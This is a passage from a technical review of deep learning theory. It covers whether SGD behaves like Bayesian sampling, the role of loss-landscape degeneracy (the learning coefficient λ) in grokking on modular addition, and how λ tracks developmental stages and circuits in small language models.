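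In the two-weight network, gradient descent and random sampling can find the same function but represent it differently. Random sampling on the curve ab = 1 gives equal weight to equal ranges of ln a, so if a and b are drawn evenly between −10 and 10, the size of a lies between ½ and 2 in only about 30% of the fits. Gradient flow from small weights ends with a near 1 or −1 almost every time. Most tests of the volume hypothesis compare only the networks' outputs, so they would not detect this difference.

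### Why a large volume would help

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, recount an argument for why random sampling can generalize. Suppose a random draw computes the target function with probability one in a million. The sampler then needs about a million draws on average to find the target, and it can go wrong only if it first draws a bad function, meaning one that is wrong on more than 10% of inputs, that still fits the data. A bad function fits 200 random examples with probability below 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the chance that any of a million draws is bad and still fits is below one in a thousand. A target a million times rarer would need only about 130 more examples for the same guarantee.

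The argument works only if the target function fills enough of the volume of parameter space. Many studies find that random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones, and Pakman and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of this simplicity bias. Generalization depends on the target as well as on the landscape, because the large volume of simple functions would not help if the true answers came from a random lookup table.

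### Counting functions

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared how likely SGD and random sampling are to find each particular function. They used two-class tasks and counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels on a fixed test set. Even 100 test images allow about 10³⁰ labelings. In each experiment they trained between 10,000 and a million networks, usually stopping each run as soon as it fitted all the training labels, and counted how often each labeling appeared. They then estimated how probable the same labelings would be if weights were sampled at random and only networks that fit all the training labels were kept. This is Bayesian learning with the distribution of random weights as the prior.

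The probability that SGD finds a function was strongly correlated with the function's Bayesian probability. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on data that included film reviews and images of digits and clothing. The Bayesian probabilities of functions that fit the training data ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found functions from the tiny group with the highest probabilities. Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD behaves like a Bayesian sampler to a first approximation. The choice of optimizer, batch size and step size caused smaller differences.

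Sampling the Bayesian probabilities directly was not possible, so the comparison used an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. Such networks usually train lazily, meaning their internal representations barely change, so agreement between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling in that limit is weak evidence about learned representations.

### Guess and check

In 2022, Chiang and colleagues avoided this approximation by drawing random weights until a network classified every training image correctly, a method they called guess and check. These random networks did about as well on new images as trained networks whose loss was similar after correcting for the size of the weights. They concluded that SGD's own bias was a secondary effect.

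Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of this result to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD with every weight drawn between −1 and 1, which makes the outputs large. Once such a network classifies the training images correctly, its loss and gradient are tiny, so SGD barely improves it. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks on 16 examples to distinguish the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy on new images, and guess and check reached 82.8%. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because multiplying a layer of a ReLU network by a positive number doesn't change the predicted class.

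They also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted the training data perfectly, yet SGD improved nearly all of them, and the results resembled those of ordinary SGD. In this setting, the networks that generalized well filled only a small part of the region with zero training error.

Part of SGD's advantage comes from lowering the loss even after the network classifies the training images correctly, which moves the decision boundary further from the images. Guess and check accepts any network that classifies them correctly. The difference in loss doesn't explain the whole advantage, though. After one pass through the data, the SGD networks had about the same range of normalized losses as the random ones, and they still did better at equal loss.

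Widening the networks helped SGD but left guess and check about the same. Adding layers made guess and check worse and either hurt SGD or left it the same. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for very small datasets. They could not use more than 32 training images, because guessing 32 binary labels at random succeeds only about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

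### What changes with more data

Pakman and colleagues reached 600 images, in ten classes, by using networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics to estimate how many of these networks fit the training data at each level of test accuracy. The algorithm proposes flipping a few weights at a time and keeps an estimated count for every combination of training and test accuracy. It always accepts a move to a combination with a lower count, but only sometimes accepts a move to one with a higher count. Every visit raises the count for the current combination. Once the algorithm visits all combinations about equally often, the counts show the relative number of networks with each combination.

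The table gives the test accuracy of a typical random fit and of networks trained by gradient methods, for the basic architecture with about 76,000 parameters.

| Images | Training examples | Random fit | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Digits (MNIST) | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| Digits (MNIST) | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
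| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Pakman and colleagues tested three architectures on both datasets with both gradient methods, giving twelve gaps between trained and random networks. All twelve gaps shrank as the number of examples rose from 30 to 300. From 300 to 600, eight shrank and four grew. With 600 examples, the trained networks were still 5.4 to 13.5 percentage points ahead.

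The trend is less clear if we compare the ratio of error rates. With 30 digits, random fits of the basic architecture made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 digits they made 2.2 times as many. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The gap in percentage points may therefore shrink partly because every method improves, which leaves less room for them to differ.

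Pakman and colleagues suggest that their result could reconcile Peleg and Hein's experiments with work by Yang and colleagues (2026). Yang and colleagues used more data and sampled networks by simulating molecular motion. In many of their models, typical low-loss networks generalized at least as well as carefully trained ones. The amount of data is a plausible explanation for the disagreement, but the two studies also used different models and sampling methods.

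More data also changes which basins are large. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different amounts of data and compared their basins in the loss landscape of a small dataset. From each network they moved in 500 random directions and recorded the distance r at which the training loss passed a threshold. A basin's volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ, where n is the number of parameters, so if n is 100,000, making a basin 1% wider in every direction multiplies its volume by about 10⁴³².

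On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on a small dataset had the largest basins and generalized worst. Networks trained on more data also fitted the small dataset, but had much smaller basins in that dataset's loss landscape. So gradient descent found large basins, as the volume hypothesis predicts, but the best solutions were in small ones. Adding data shrank almost every basin, but shrank those of poor solutions faster, until the better solutions had the largest basins. Networks trained on additional wrong labels also had small basins, so a small basin does not indicate good generalization.

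On a spiral-shaped toy dataset and in modular arithmetic, however, training sometimes found basins smaller than those of networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small basins may together fill more volume than one large basin. If so, the hypothesis could still hold, but measuring single basins can't test this. The method also counts only the points that a straight line from the trained network can reach without crossing the threshold, and a few unusually long directions can dominate the average.

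### If the noise were the same everywhere

Theory gives a reason to expect SGD to resemble Bayesian sampling. If a particle moves downhill on a loss surface L while receiving random kicks that are equally strong everywhere and in every direction, it eventually visits each point with probability proportional to e^(−L/T), where the temperature T depends on the strength of the kicks. At the right temperature, and with L scaled to the amount of data, this distribution is the Bayesian posterior. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) proposed using SGD with a constant step size as an approximate posterior sampler. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) derived the correspondence for gradient noise with constant strength and no preferred direction.

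Larsson studied what such noise does to a run that is already on the solution set. His equation is

dX = −β∇V dt + √2 dB,

where V is the loss, B is Brownian motion (a continuous random walk) and β is large. Consider V = x⁴y², which is zero on the line y = 0, where λ is ½, and on the more degenerate line x = 0, where λ is ¼. Suppose the run starts on the line y = 0, at x = 3.

1. The noise makes y fluctuate rapidly around zero. At a fixed x, the average of βx⁴y² quickly settles at ½.
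2. The loss pushes x with force −4βx³y², which equals −4(βx⁴y²)/x. Substituting the average gives −2/x.
3. So x follows dx = −(2/x)dt + √2 dB. On average x² falls by 2 per unit of time, so the run takes 4.5 units on average to get from x = 3 to zero.
4. On the line x = 0, x fluctuates rapidly and y moves slowly. The average of βx⁴y² is now ¼, and the force on y is −1/(2y). This force is too weak to overcome the random spreading, so y² grows by 1 per unit of time on average. The run keeps moving along x = 0 and does not return to the other line.

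The pull in step 3 comes from the valley around y = 0, whose width is proportional to 1/x². A random walker drifts towards the wide end of a valley because there is more room there.

If the two lines are equally degenerate, as they are for the loss a²b² of the two-weight network with target 0, the run reaches the point where they cross and stays there. Both weights are then zero, so the hidden neuron's activation is zero, whatever it was before. In this case, noise and geometry would together determine the representation.

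Larsson's theorem applies to any nonnegative, real-analytic loss. It divides the solution set into pieces on which λ and its multiplicity are constant, and derives a candidate for the random motion on each piece. This motion can leave a piece only by reaching a more degenerate one or by leaving the region under study. If real training behaved like this, it would move towards low λ, as the Bayesian posterior does with more data.

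Larsson has not proved that the noisy process converges to the candidate motion, or that the motions on separate pieces join into a single process. The theorem assumes that the noise is equal in all directions and that the loss is analytic, which generally excludes ReLU networks. One unit of time corresponds to about 1/η² steps of size η, so the motion may be too slow to matter in an ordinary training run. The theorem also concerns the loss on a fixed training set, while Watanabe's λ describes the expected loss over the whole data distribution.

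### Where the noise of SGD disappears

SGD's noise depends on the current parameters and can vanish at a degenerate solution. For example, a model with parameters x and y that outputs x²yz for an input z has the loss x⁴y² when the labels are zero plus random noise. On the solution set, the gradient from one example is proportional to the label noise times (2xy, x²), so it vanishes where x = 0.

On the line y = 0 this vector is (0, x²), so the noise pushes the run across the valley. According to the label-noise theory described earlier, the run then drifts towards x = 0, but each halving of x takes four times as long as the one before. On the line x = 0 the vector is zero, so a run that starts there doesn't move. Larsson's noise would keep it moving along the line.

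Corlouer and Mace, in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, observed similar behavior in simulated models with one or two parameters. In one model, the loss rose quadratically on both sides of a line of solutions. SGD zigzagged along the line to its most degenerate point, where the Bayesian posterior also concentrates. In another, the loss rose more slowly than quadratically. SGD runs got stuck as they approached the line and stayed spread out along it, even though no barrier separated them from the most degenerate point. The posterior, by contrast, concentrated increasingly around that point as the number of examples grew.

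With one parameter and a large enough step size, SGD crossed a barrier from a sharp minimum to a degenerate one. When both minima were degenerate, no run crossed from the less degenerate one to the more degenerate one. So SGD can favor degenerate minima over sharp ones, as Bayesian sampling does, without ranking degenerate minima by λ.

Corlouer and Mace explain this by showing that the covariance of the noise near a critical point is proportional to the Hessian. To leading order, directions with no curvature therefore receive no noise. Their proof covers models that are analytic in the parameters and linear in the inputs, which excludes most neural networks.

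In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) try to express the difference between SGD and Bayesian learning in a single formula. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, where some low-loss regions are hard to reach. If training reaches a steady state, the resulting distribution is a tempered posterior, which weights the loss by a factor that depends on λ. To test this, they trained many identical networks on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD favored one cluster more than an approximate Bayesian sampler did. After they corrected for tempering, the two distributions almost matched, with a KL divergence of 0.009 (identical distributions have a divergence of zero).

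This is weaker support than it seems, because the correction contains a length scale that Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose by checking how well the predicted distribution matched the observed one. They also report that, in several image and language models, the distance the weights travel follows a power law in time with exponent d/(2λ). But they calculated d from the measured exponent, so any value of λ would fit equally well, and the fit supports the power law but not the role of λ in it.

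### Noise and the order of learning

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that SGD noise does not change the order in which these networks learn the modes of their data. The networks learned the modes in order of strength under both gradient flow and SGD, although each mode took longer to learn under SGD.

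The two-weight network shows why the noise has little effect. If the weights are equal, the target is s and the inputs are random, the noise in the learned strength p is proportional to p(s − p). It is small at the start, largest when the network has half learned the mode, and zero when it has finished. Corlouer and colleagues derived the general form for deep linear networks whose weights are balanced and aligned with the data, and the main results held approximately in experiments without these assumptions. Without label noise, the final distribution for each mode is concentrated at the single value that gradient flow reaches. With label noise, it is approximately a Boltzmann distribution, the e^(−L/T) form above.

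Corlouer and colleagues also cite a 2023 result by Wang and Jacot that in deep linear networks, SGD noise cannot move the weights from a lower rank to a higher one, though noise of constant strength sometimes can. SGD may therefore be unable to return to a higher-rank solution once it has collapsed to a lower-rank one, whereas a Bayesian sampler that runs long enough can revisit every region.

### Pentagons and hexagons

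The toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes it possible to compare the representations that Bayesian learning and SGD prefer. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not perpendicular. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a version with six features and two hidden dimensions. The network computes

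f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

and tries to reproduce its input, in which only one feature is active at a time. Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one feature. Chen and colleagues proved that the loss has critical points at which the arrows form regular polygons.

| Configuration | Arrows | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Five arrows 72° apart, sixth feature ignored | 7 | 0.0687 |
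| Pentagon with one positive bias | The same, but the sixth output is a constant guess | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | Six arrows 60° apart | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The values of λ for the plain pentagon and the hexagon come from counting the directions that raise the loss and halving that number. The model has 12 weights and 6 biases. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions around the hexagon and a λ of 17/2. At the pentagon, the two coordinates of the unused arrow and its bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss, which leaves 14 directions and a λ of 7.

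The free-energy formula predicts that a Bayesian learner will prefer the pentagon below about 600 examples and the hexagon above that. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior and found the switch between 600 and 700. The theory therefore succeeds in predicting a change in the hidden representation from the loss and λ, although at such sample sizes the terms the formula treats as constant can also matter.

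SGD passed through configurations from the same family. Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples, starting some near a four-sided configuration and others at samples from the posterior for 100 examples. The loss stayed level near one critical point, then dropped suddenly and levelled off near another. The estimated λ rose at each drop in the loss and stayed level between drops.

Several SGD runs moved from a four-sided configuration to the pentagon and then to the pentagon with one positive bias. None was seen to move from a pentagon to the hexagon, although the hexagon had higher posterior probability at that sample size. A network stuck at a pentagon doesn't represent the sixth feature in its hidden layer. In this model, geometry predicts the likely representations and the Bayesian choice among them, but SGD's choice also depends on which transitions it can make.

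Chen and colleagues therefore propose only a one-way link, called the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Whenever training moves from one configuration to another, the Bayesian posterior should also switch between the same two at some sample size. A switch in the posterior need not have a matching transition in training, as the hexagon shows. Their analysis supported the hypothesis for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two. The estimates of λ were sometimes negative at the most degenerate configurations, so they trust the order of the estimates but not the values.

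### Degeneracy at a saddle

Levine poses an open problem, which is to prove or refute the opposing staircases in deep linear networks, where the path of gradient flow is known exactly. Each plateau lies near a saddle at which the network has learned only the strongest modes. Because λ is not defined at a saddle, a solution must first find a suitable replacement and then determine whether it rises each time the loss falls.

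Levine suggests one candidate, a two-sided exponent. It is based on the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, rather than those with loss below a limit. The exponent measures how fast this volume shrinks as ε goes to zero.

A short calculation suggests that this candidate is too coarse. Near a saddle, some settings have higher loss than the saddle and others have lower loss. Any straight line from a lower one to a higher one crosses the band of settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, and stays in it for a length of at least 2ε/M, where M is the steepest slope nearby. The band's volume therefore shrinks no faster than ε, so the exponent is at most 1 at every saddle, however many modes the network has learned. In the two-weight network, the exponent even moves in the wrong direction, from 1 at the saddle at the origin to ½ at the solutions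 on ab = 1. The value at the origin is 1 because the loss there is about 1 − 2ab, and the area where |2ab| is below ε is proportional to ε ln(1/ε) for small ε.

A measure that rises with each learned mode would have to depend on more than this volume. Levine proposes running the sampling estimator of λ along a simulated staircase as a first check. The problem dates from September 2026 and still appears to be open.

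## Does geometry decide which algorithm a network learns for modular addition?

Addition modulo p wraps around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 6 = 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The whole task is a table of p² sums. A network trains on some of them and has to infer the rest, giving a score to each of the p possible answers for every sum. Researchers know in unusual detail how trained networks do this, so they can ask whether the loss landscape favors one mechanism over another.

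Modular addition is the standard example of grokking, in which a network generalizes abruptly, long after it has fitted its training data. The training loss may barely change when this happens. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports 20 runs on addition modulo 31 in which accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to above 90% while the training loss varied by less than 8%. Meanwhile, the share of the variation in hidden activations that depends only on a + b rose from about 2% to 12%. The paper's training rule takes steps of fixed length, so the weights keep moving even when the gradient is small.

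### Clocks and pizzas

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarizes the mechanism that Nanda and colleagues, among others, found in networks that had grokked:

1. For a few frequencies k, the first layer turns each number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p).
2. Hidden neurons combine the points for a and b into the cosine and sine of 2πk(a + b)/p.
3. The score of each candidate answer c is the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over the chosen frequencies, which is largest when c is the right answer.

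Frequencies k and p − k give the same cosine, so there are (p − 1)/2 different nonzero frequencies. One is enough in principle, but with p = 113 the right answer then scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.998. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) lists the five main frequencies of one trained transformer as 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

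Neurons that square their input can do the second step exactly. Writing w for 2πk/p,

(cos wa + cos wb)² + (sin wa − sin wb)² = 2 + 2 cos w(a + b).

Two neurons therefore produce the cosine, and two more produce the sine in a similar way. ReLU neurons can do this approximately. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network built from any nonzero frequencies, with random phases, adds correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider.

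Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, credits Zhong and colleagues with showing that two mechanisms can solve the task, the clock and the pizza. The clock follows the three steps above, so its scores depend only on a + b − c. The pizza uses the midpoint between the points for a and b. Modulo 5 with k = 1, the pairs (0, 0), (1, 4) and (2, 3) all sum to 0, and their midpoints lie on the horizontal axis at 1, 0.31 and −0.81. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center, like a cut across a pizza, so the line identifies the answer, but a midpoint near the center gives a weak signal. The pizza multiplies each cosine in the score by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, so the right answer scores 1, 0.31 and 0.81 for these three pairs. A pair with a weak signal at one frequency can have a strong signal at another.

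Real networks follow the clock formula only approximately. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that, on addition modulo 31, the formula explained 57% of the variation in a reference network's scores. It explained 42% and 90% of the variation for networks trained with two other learning rules. The learning rule can therefore affect the mechanism too.

### Memorizing and generalizing solutions

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that grokking is a move from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one that is more degenerate and has a lower local learning coefficient λ. They derive formulas for λ in networks with one hidden layer of K neurons that each square their input.

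Each neuron has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the network's function unchanged, so only 3p − 1 of the neuron's 3p independent weight directions affect the function. If the contributions of different neurons don't overlap, λ is K(3p − 1)/2 for K neurons. For the memorizing solution, Cullen and colleagues assume that training changes only the output weights and leaves the first layer at its random initial values. Then λ is at most pK/2. It equals pK/2 if the neurons' activations are linearly independent, which is the case for random weights when there are fewer neurons than examples.

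The network in their main experiment had p = 53 and 1,024 neurons, for which the formulas give:

| Solution | λ |
|---|---|
| Memorizing, first layer frozen | 27,136 |
| Generalizing, 1,024 distinct neurons | 80,896 |
| Generalizing, 343 distinct neurons | 27,097 |
| Generalizing, 105 distinct neurons | 8,295 |

So the generalizing solution is more degenerate only if it uses fewer than about a third of the neurons and the rest are silent or duplicated. This is possible in principle, since 105 neurons are enough for an exact Fourier solution, with four for each of the 26 frequencies and one for a constant.

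The comparison has several weaknesses. The memorizing formula freezes the first layer, so it counts only output weights. If a memorizing network used 1,024 distinct neurons and both layers were free to move, the other formula would give it 80,896 too. The figures for fewer distinct neurons ignore the spare neurons, although small changes can switch a silent neuron back on and raise the loss. The value 80,896 is also too high for an ordinary solution, where the loss rises quadratically in every direction that isn't flat. At such a solution, λ can't exceed half the number of outputs, and the full table has only 53³ = 148,877 outputs, which limits λ to about 74,000. Cullen and colleagues present their formula as a reference value and say that λ may be lower in trained networks.

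Their experiments also make it unlikely that the generalizing solution uses only a small, fixed number of distinct neurons. Networks of every width generalized, but the final estimate of λ grew in proportion to width. They conclude that a wide network is not just a small one with redundant neurons added. The solution could still use a fixed fraction of the neurons, less than one third, but they did not count how many it uses.

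### Which solution, and when

Cullen and colleagues trained the 53-number network on 40% of the table, with 100 random seeds, and estimated λ from the training examples alone. After the network had fitted these examples, the estimate rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply. The sum of the curvatures followed the same course until the network had generalized. The sum then began to rise while the estimate of λ kept falling until it levelled off, so the estimate measured something that total curvature did not. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the representation while the remaining directions became steeper.

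The fall in λ fits their account, but it doesn't show that low λ attracted the network, because weight decay could have produced both the fall and the generalization. Changing the sampler's settings changed the estimates of λ by orders of magnitude, so their absolute values mean little and can't be checked directly against the table above.

Cullen and colleagues distinguish which solution is preferred from when training reaches it. In the Bayesian theory, λ multiplies ln n, where n is the number of examples, not the number of training steps. Because n is fixed during a run, the Bayesian preference is too, so it cannot explain why one network generalizes after 2,000 steps and another after 20,000. Cullen and colleagues attribute the timing to the dynamics of optimization, which they study only by experiment.

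Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*. They randomly relabeled the rows, columns and answers of the table for addition modulo 97 in ten different ways, and trained 30 networks on the relabeled tables. All 30 generalized, with a median final accuracy of 100%, but at different times. The optimizer's random seed accounted for about 93% of the variance in when they generalized.

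Gu and colleagues also offer a different reason for the preference, based on the size of the weights. They consider the networks with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that score each correct training answer at least 1 higher than any other answer. They proved that, for any modulus, if training covers a fixed fraction of the addition table, even the worst of these networks approaches perfect accuracy on the unseen sums as the table grows. Weight decay could therefore favor generalization even if λ plays no role, although their experiments do not establish that training reaches one of these smallest-weight networks.

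### Why the landscape cannot choose a frequency

Multiplying every number in a correct sum modulo p by the same nonzero m gives another correct sum. With p = 7 and m = 2, for example, 3 + 6 = 2 becomes 6 + 5 = 4. This permutes the entries of the full addition table. Replacing a network's weight for each input a with its weight for input ma, and doing the same for the answers, leaves the loss on the full table unchanged. But cos(2πka/p) becomes cos(2πkma/p), so a neuron with frequency k now has frequency km.

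If p is prime, multiplying by some m turns any nonzero frequency into any other. Modulo 7, doubling takes frequency 1 to 2 and 2 to 4, which is equivalent to 3. Permuting the weights preserves distances and volumes, so the matching solutions have the same curvatures, sum of squared weights and λ. Gu and colleagues proved a related result for their smallest-weight solutions, which any renaming of the inputs and answers maps onto each other.

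The argument also applies to training. If the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, the permuted start is as likely as the original, and gradient descent from it follows the permuted path. Over many random starts, networks trained on the full table must therefore learn every nonzero frequency equally often. Since the landscape makes all these frequencies available, the starting weights or the random choice of batches must determine which ones a particular network learns.

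Studies of training support this. Memana describes work by He, Wang and colleagues in which frequencies compete within each neuron, and their initial strengths and phases influence which one dominates. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) analyzes a network with complex-valued weights that start very small. The network learns frequencies greedily, and each one removes 1/p of the initial loss. The starting strengths have the same distribution for every frequency, so the network learns the frequencies in random order. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), when training used the full table, each neuron settled on one frequency, and each frequency had nearly the same number of neurons.

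Training on only part of the table breaks the symmetry, because multiplying by m generally turns the training sums into a different set. A particular training set may therefore favor some frequencies, but these preferences average out over random training sets.

The landscape can also favor some combinations of frequencies over others. For p = 13, frequencies 1 and 2 together give the right answer a score of 2 and the closest wrong answer a score of 1.45. With frequencies 1 and 5, the closest wrong answer scores only 0.69. Multiplying both frequencies in the first pair by the same number mod 13 never produces the second pair, so their solutions can differ in curvature, weight size or λ.

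With squared error, a network that fits the full table exactly must give the right answer a score of 1 and every other answer a score of 0. Writing this pattern as a sum of waves takes every frequency in equal amounts, so the network must use them all. A few frequencies can be enough if the fit is inexact, or if the loss, like cross-entropy, only requires the right answer to score higher than the others.

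Frequencies have counterparts in other groups, called irreducible representations. Levine reports that Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found that networks trained to multiply in a finite group use only some of these representations, and that which ones they use varies with the random seed. For addition modulo a prime, symmetry alone predicts such variation. In other groups, irreducible representations can have different dimensions, and a symmetry of the multiplication table cannot exchange two of different dimensions. Geometry could therefore make some more likely than others, even if the choice still varies from seed to seed. Testing this requires knowing how often each one appears. According to Levine, deriving these probabilities from the network's width and the strength of weight decay is an open problem.

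### Must the most degenerate solutions be Fourier solutions?

A second problem from Levine is whether low λ forces a network to use a mechanism that people can read from its weights. It concerns squaring networks with at least 2p − 1 neurons, trained with squared error on the full table for an odd number p. In some exact fits, every neuron that contributes carries a single frequency. The question is whether the exact fits with the lowest λ in a bounded region of parameter space around such a fit must all have this form.

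A proof would mean that, in this model, the solutions that Bayesian learning increasingly favors as data grow are also readable. If the answer is no, some network whose neurons mix frequencies would be at least as degenerate as any Fourier solution in the region, so low λ would not guarantee a readable mechanism. Neither answer would show which solution gradient descent finds. Neither would explain why a network learns the clock algorithm rather than the pizza algorithm, or the reverse, because the pizza's scores depend on a − b, so they cannot fit the table exactly.

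Ranking solutions by their margin does force single frequencies. The margin is the correct answer's lead over the others, measured here relative to a particular norm of the weights. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan cite a theorem by Morwani and colleagues that when a wide network with squared activations has the largest possible margin, each neuron has one frequency and the neurons together use all of them.

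But training does not always produce single-frequency neurons. Memana proved that a single ReLU neuron trained on the full table from random starting weights has a positive probability of ending up with zero output on every input while its weights still mix several frequencies. This doesn't settle Levine's question, because a single neuron cannot fit the table and the proof is about training rather than λ.

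Levine posed the question in September 2026, and no solution appears to have been published. The first case, p = 5 with nine neurons, has 135 weights and 125 outputs to match, and Levine suggests using computer algebra to look for a counterexample.

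## Does measured degeneracy track internal structure in language models?

In small language models, the estimated local learning coefficient λ changes at about the same times as the internal structure does. Researchers have also used related measurements to choose training data, and training on that data changed which algorithm a network learned. But the training data shape both the landscape and the structure, so these results don't show that degeneracy causes the structure.

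### Stages of training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer with about three million parameters on text and estimated λ throughout training. They started a new stage wherever the smoothed λ curve levelled off. They then looked for changes in the model using tests that don't involve the loss landscape. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

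| Steps | What the model learned | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow which | Predictions came closest to the frequencies of token pairs at about step 900 |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens | Loss fell faster on these than on other text, and removing position information began to hurt |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token | Attention patterns on random sequences |
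| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads | Attention to earlier copies of a token, and better predictions late in a text |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found | – |

An induction head continues repeated text. If "Marta Oblak" has appeared once and "Marta" appears again, the head finds the earlier occurrence and makes "Oblak" more likely. The induction head relies on a head in the first layer that records, at each token, which token came before it.

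The researchers drew the boundaries first and then looked for matching changes, and with enough tests some change will fall near any boundary. The boundaries also depend on how much the researchers smoothed the curve and how flat they required it to be. However, the tests for induction heads came from earlier work by Olsson and colleagues, and the first four stages appeared in all five training runs.

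Estimated λ fell during the third stage, even though the model was improving. Neither saddle-to-saddle theory nor the usual Bayesian examples predict this, because in both a model becomes more complex as its loss falls.

A second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. In two late stages, many of the weights that scale its final activations went to zero, so the output no longer depended on many other parameters. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the large fall in λ over those stages. If so, the new structure produced the degeneracy rather than resulting from it. Curvature measures revealed only one of this model's four stage boundaries.

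The published version of the paper replaced "Drives" in the title with "and", and the authors leave the causal question to future work.

### One attention head at a time

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied the same language model in more detail in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They estimated λ for a single head by varying only that head's weights, and measured the loss on particular kinds of text, such as computer code.

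To find out what each head did, the researchers replaced its output with its average and collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. Some heads attended to the previous or current token, two were induction heads, and the rest had mostly memorized common phrases. Grouping the heads by their λ curves over training gave nearly the same types. In the second layer, phrase heads with a higher final λ had memorized more phrases. But each layer has only eight heads, and the researchers chose the number of groups by eye.

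The researchers tested predictions drawn from some of the geometric measurements. The two induction heads ended with almost the same λ on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher λ on code, which suggested that it specialized in patterns common in code. Removing that head did the most damage to repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, while the other head's examples looked more like ordinary language. The code measurements also suggested that the two heads formed several thousand steps apart, and removing one head at a time confirmed this.

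In another case, the measurements suggested that some first-layer heads had switched from handling simple phrases to supporting heads in the second layer. At the end of training, cutting the influence of these first-layer heads on a second-layer head that closes brackets raised the loss on nested brackets but had little effect on unnested ones.

Two simpler measures, total curvature and one form of ablation (removing a head's contribution), ranked the heads in much the same order as λ did at the end of training. But the λ curves were less noisy than the curvature curves and distinguished the types of head better during training.

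The stages were less stable than in the first study. Wang and colleagues trained three more models, and in some of them λ for the whole model never went through a falling stage. On several datasets, the falling stage began about 1,000 steps earlier than before. They think the likely reason is a change in the sampler's settings, which raised nβ (the weight on low loss) from 23 to 30.

### A known circuit in a billion-parameter model

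Urdshals and colleagues had already estimated λ for whole language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but they had no independently identified mechanism to compare it with. Ji, Wang and Sun supplied such a mechanism for Pythia-1B in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). They studied how the model completes strings of nested brackets, which it does correctly about 60% of the time.

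They first identified the circuit by intervention alone. They removed each of the model's 144 components (attention heads and the fully connected blocks between them), restored some of them, and traced signals from one component to the next. This gave a circuit of 26 components. To check the circuit, they removed the part of the activations that encodes which brackets are still open, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

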